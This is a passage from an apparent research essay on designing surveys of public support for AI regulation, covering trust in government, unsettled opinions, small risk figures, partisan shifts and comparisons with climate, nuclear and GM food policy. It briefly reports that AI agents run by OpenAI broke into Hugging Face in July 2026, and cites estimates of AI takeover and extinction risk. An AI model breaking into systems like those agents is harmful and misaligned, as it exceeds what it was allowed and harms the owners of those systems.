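Three interviews cannot settle this disagreement when the public is evenly split on a yes-or-no question. Whether 70% of people guess or everyone has a real but wavering opinion, 73% of those who gave the same answer twice should give it a third time. A fourth interview would hardly help, because the share of people expected to give the same answer all four times is 39% under the guessing model and 36% under the wavering model.

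Opinions about AI show some signs of being poorly formed. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviewed surveys from several countries and found that many people hold mixed or inconsistent views. In one American survey from January 2023, 46% said AI would do equal amounts of harm and good, which was the most common answer. Some respondents may have thought this through, but it is also an easy answer for people with no opinion.

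If many respondents have no settled view on AI regulation, a survey could understate or overstate the influence of trust. If trust changes support by 0.5 points among the 30% with a settled view, and everyone else answers at random, the whole sample will show an effect of only 0.15 points. But people with no view who have just answered four questions about politicians may use those answers to judge the rule, creating a link between trust and support that did not exist before the interview.

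Researchers can test for both problems by asking about the same rules again two weeks later and leaving the trust questions out of one of the two interviews, chosen at random. If trust predicts support only when the trust questions come first, the survey created the link. Respondents should also be able to answer "I have not thought about this", which would identify some who would otherwise guess.

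Converse found unsettled opinions even on long-running issues such as foreign aid and school desegregation, so climate surveys, like surveys about AI, have probably recorded many such opinions.

### Does ignorance make trust matter more?

*Perception of Hazards* (Siegrist and Cvetkovich, 2000) gives a reason to expect trust to matter more for AI than for climate change. In the study, 91 people, reportedly students at an American university, rated the risks and benefits of 25 hazardous technologies and activities, their own knowledge of each, and their trust in the authorities managing it.

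Among the 91 students, trust was strongly correlated with judged risks and benefits for hazards they knew little about, but there was no significant correlation for hazards they knew well. In a sample this small, a correlation has to be above about 0.2 to be significant, so trust may also have had a modest influence on judgements of familiar hazards. Siegrist's later review, *Trust and Risk Perception* (2019), acknowledges that researchers have often questioned how important trust is, and argues that the form of trust matters too.

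Most people have had longer to learn about climate change than about advanced AI, so these results predict that trust matters more for AI. But the seven-country survey by Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear link between trusting the government and believing that AI requires regulation. Several explanations could reconcile this finding with the prediction.

Siegrist and Cvetkovich studied judgements of risk, while the seven-country survey asked about regulation. People who trust the authorities may think AI is safer and so see less need for rules, but they may also expect any rules to work better. Lundgren and Tallberg held perceived risk fixed in their regression, which removes any effect trust has on support through perceived risk. That adjustment cannot fully explain the weak link between trust and support, because the two were almost uncorrelated even without it. If trust strongly affected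 perceived risk, something else must have cancelled the resulting effect on support.

The surveys also measured different kinds of trust. The American students rated the authorities responsible for each hazard, while respondents in the seven-country survey reported their confidence in the government as a whole. Many of those respondents may not think of their government as managing AI.

A third possibility is that well-informed people diluted the result, but the numbers do not support it. About 23% of respondents in the seven-country survey answered all three factual questions about AI correctly. Suppose that trust made no difference to them. Even at the top of the confidence interval, the gap between high-trust and low-trust people among the other 77% would be

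0.28 / 0.77 ≈ 0.36 points on a seven-point scale.

That is still a much weaker link than the one between trust and support for climate policy.

The most convincing explanation is that the regulation question named neither a cost nor a regulator, so people had little reason to base their answers on trust. Researchers could test this by checking whether trust has a larger effect on support for a rule with a stated cost among people who know little about AI. They should ask people to rate their own knowledge, as Siegrist and Cvetkovich did, because one of the three factual questions asked respondents to identify Anthropic as an AI company, which a person can do without knowing how an AI system might escape human control.

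### Small and disputed probabilities

People respond weakly to differences between small risks. The economist Howard Kunreuther and colleagues described a chemical plant to people and gave them different figures, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million, for the chance that it would kill someone living nearby. People who saw only one figure rated the plant about equally safe whichever figure it was. People could tell the risks apart only when they also read detailed comparisons with more familiar dangers, such as car accidents.

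Researchers also disagree about the size of the AI risk. Jones used a 1% risk of extinction as his baseline and cited a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was at least 5%, while Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% in a single year. Pollsters who give respondents one of these numbers are taking a side, and respondents may ignore the number anyway.

If respondents doubt the risk figure they are given, the survey cannot show how large a risk would justify a given price. It can still compare trust with concern for future generations, because everyone reads the same number, unless some groups believe that number more than others. People who trust the government may also trust official experts, accept a figure of 1 in 100 and support the rule because they are frightened. A researcher could then mistake their belief in the experts for confidence in the regulator.

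The survey should therefore ask respondents for their own estimate of the danger after they have rated the rules. It should also give different groups different probabilities, such as 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, each next to a familiar risk such as the average American's lifetime chance of dying in a car crash, which is close to 1 in 100. In the illustrative model, multiplying the probability by ten also multiplies the rule's benefit by ten. If support hardly differs between the groups, people are not weighing the size of the risk as the model assumes, and researchers should not use their answers to calculate what they would pay to reduce it.

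### Party positions that are still forming

Americans' views on AI have started to divide by party. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI could end humanity. The latest figures in the article are 61% and 44%. In three of the polls Hendrix compares, all from September and October 2026, Democrats were 22 to 27 percentage points more likely than Republicans to say that AI is moving too fast, or that companies should slow down or stop. The gap was only 10 points in a Fox News poll in January, though the wording differed.

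Politicians have given voters reasons to take sides. President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". He later announced that AI companies had agreed to voluntary safety measures instead of new federal rules, Claims Journal reports. Democrats attacked his resistance to regulation in the midterm campaign.

The relationship between trust in the government and support for regulation may change after an election or a change of policy. Suppose each extra standard deviation of trust raises support for a licence by 0.3 points, because people expect better enforcement, and also moves people 0.3 points towards the government's position. If the government opposes the licence, the two effects cancel and trust seems irrelevant. If the government supports it, trust adds 0.6 points. Researchers surveying the same public would reject the trust explanation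 in the first case and accept it in the second. Fairbrother and colleagues found a similar reversal in Poland, where the government opposed some climate policies.

An experiment can separate the effect of confidence in enforcement from the effect of following the government. Half the respondents could be told that the government supports a licence, and the other half told that the government opposes it. If trust raises respondents' support by 0.6 points in the first group and has no effect in the second, the average of the two (0.3) is the effect of confidence in enforcement, and half the difference (also 0.3) is the effect of following the government.

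Party leaders may have less influence than this example assumes. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 39% of Americans trust neither party to handle AI well, and that 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too quickly despite the president's position. The political scientist Zaller, known for a theory of how elites shape public opinion, later wrote that his theory gave too little weight to opinions that elites cannot easily change.

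People may also trust a regulator more than the politicians in office. MediaPost reported in October 2026 that 74% of American voters wanted a bipartisan agency to regulate AI. Survey answers about trust in such an agency should depend less on who is president than answers about trust in "the government".

### Incidents between interviews

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If a survey held some interviews in June and others in August, researchers could mistake the effect of this news for a difference between countries, or between people who answer quickly and people who need reminders. If an incident happens between the two halves of a survey, respondents' trust in labs may also have fallen by the time they rate the rules.

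Public opinion about AI can change quickly. Dreksler and colleagues report that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, though they also note that few surveys have tracked opinion over time. The effect of the Hugging Face break-in is harder to isolate. In the Quinnipiac poll, opposition to a local data centre grew from 65% in March to 72% in September, but concern about electricity prices could explain that increase.

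An incident also may not make everyone want new laws. *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's own chief executive, Clément Delangue, argued after the attack that existing cyber laws are probably sufficient. People who already trusted the law may have seen the attack as a crime it covers, while others may have seen it as proof that the law had failed.

Researchers can limit the problem by interviewing in every country during the same weeks and inviting respondents in random order. If an incident then happens halfway through, the people interviewed before and after it will be similar, and comparing them will show how much the news changed trust and support. This would not prove that lower trust in labs caused higher support, because the news would also make AI seem more dangerous.

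### Nuclear power and genetically modified food

Defenders of the climate comparison can reply that climate change was once unfamiliar too. It became a prominent political issue only in the late 1980s, when American parties were less divided over it than they are now. Opinion about AI could likewise become more settled and more partisan as people learn about it.

The comparison with climate policy is a good reason to use the same survey designs but a weaker reason to expect the same results. Fairbrother and colleagues ran their four-country survey in 2019, after three decades of public argument about climate change, so it shows how trust works on a mature issue. Repeating an AI survey every year could show whether its results were moving towards those for climate change.

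Nuclear power is closer to AI than climate policy is in some respects. Specialists run a technology that few people understand, and an accident can harm people who are alive today. Lundgren and Tallberg also make this comparison and note that opinions on regulating nuclear energy respond strongly to perceived risk and to dramatic events.

The psychologists Vivianne Visschers and Michael Siegrist surveyed the same Swiss people before and after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. Acceptance of nuclear power and trust in those responsible for it both fell. But trust remained strongly linked to how people judged the risks and benefits, and the accident did not seem to change how these attitudes were connected. If AI is similar, an AI incident between interviews will distort estimates of average support more than estimates of how trust relates to support.

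In *Trust me, I'm a politician*, Pidgeon (2000) argued that trust and control explain why people accept the risks of alcohol but are cautious about genetically modified food. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon later used three sets of British survey data to examine whether trust in regulators leads people to accept the food or the other way around. Their results suggested that trust mostly reflected how acceptable people already found the food.

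The same could be true of AI, since people who are excited about it are more likely to trust their country to regulate it. A correlation between trust in a regulator and support for its rules would then be weak evidence of what causes support. Randomly assigning the regulator avoids this problem, because respondents' feelings about AI cannot influence which regulator they read about.

Climate policy is still the best comparison for studying how cost affects public support. Researchers have run experiments that randomly vary the cost of climate policies, and voters have accepted or rejected actual policies at the polls. Climate policy also shares a problem with AI that nuclear power and genetically modified food mostly lack. A country that closes its own reactors or bans the sale of modified food gets much of the benefit even if no other country does the same. If it cuts emissions or pauses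 AI development alone, its people bear the cost and most of the danger remains.
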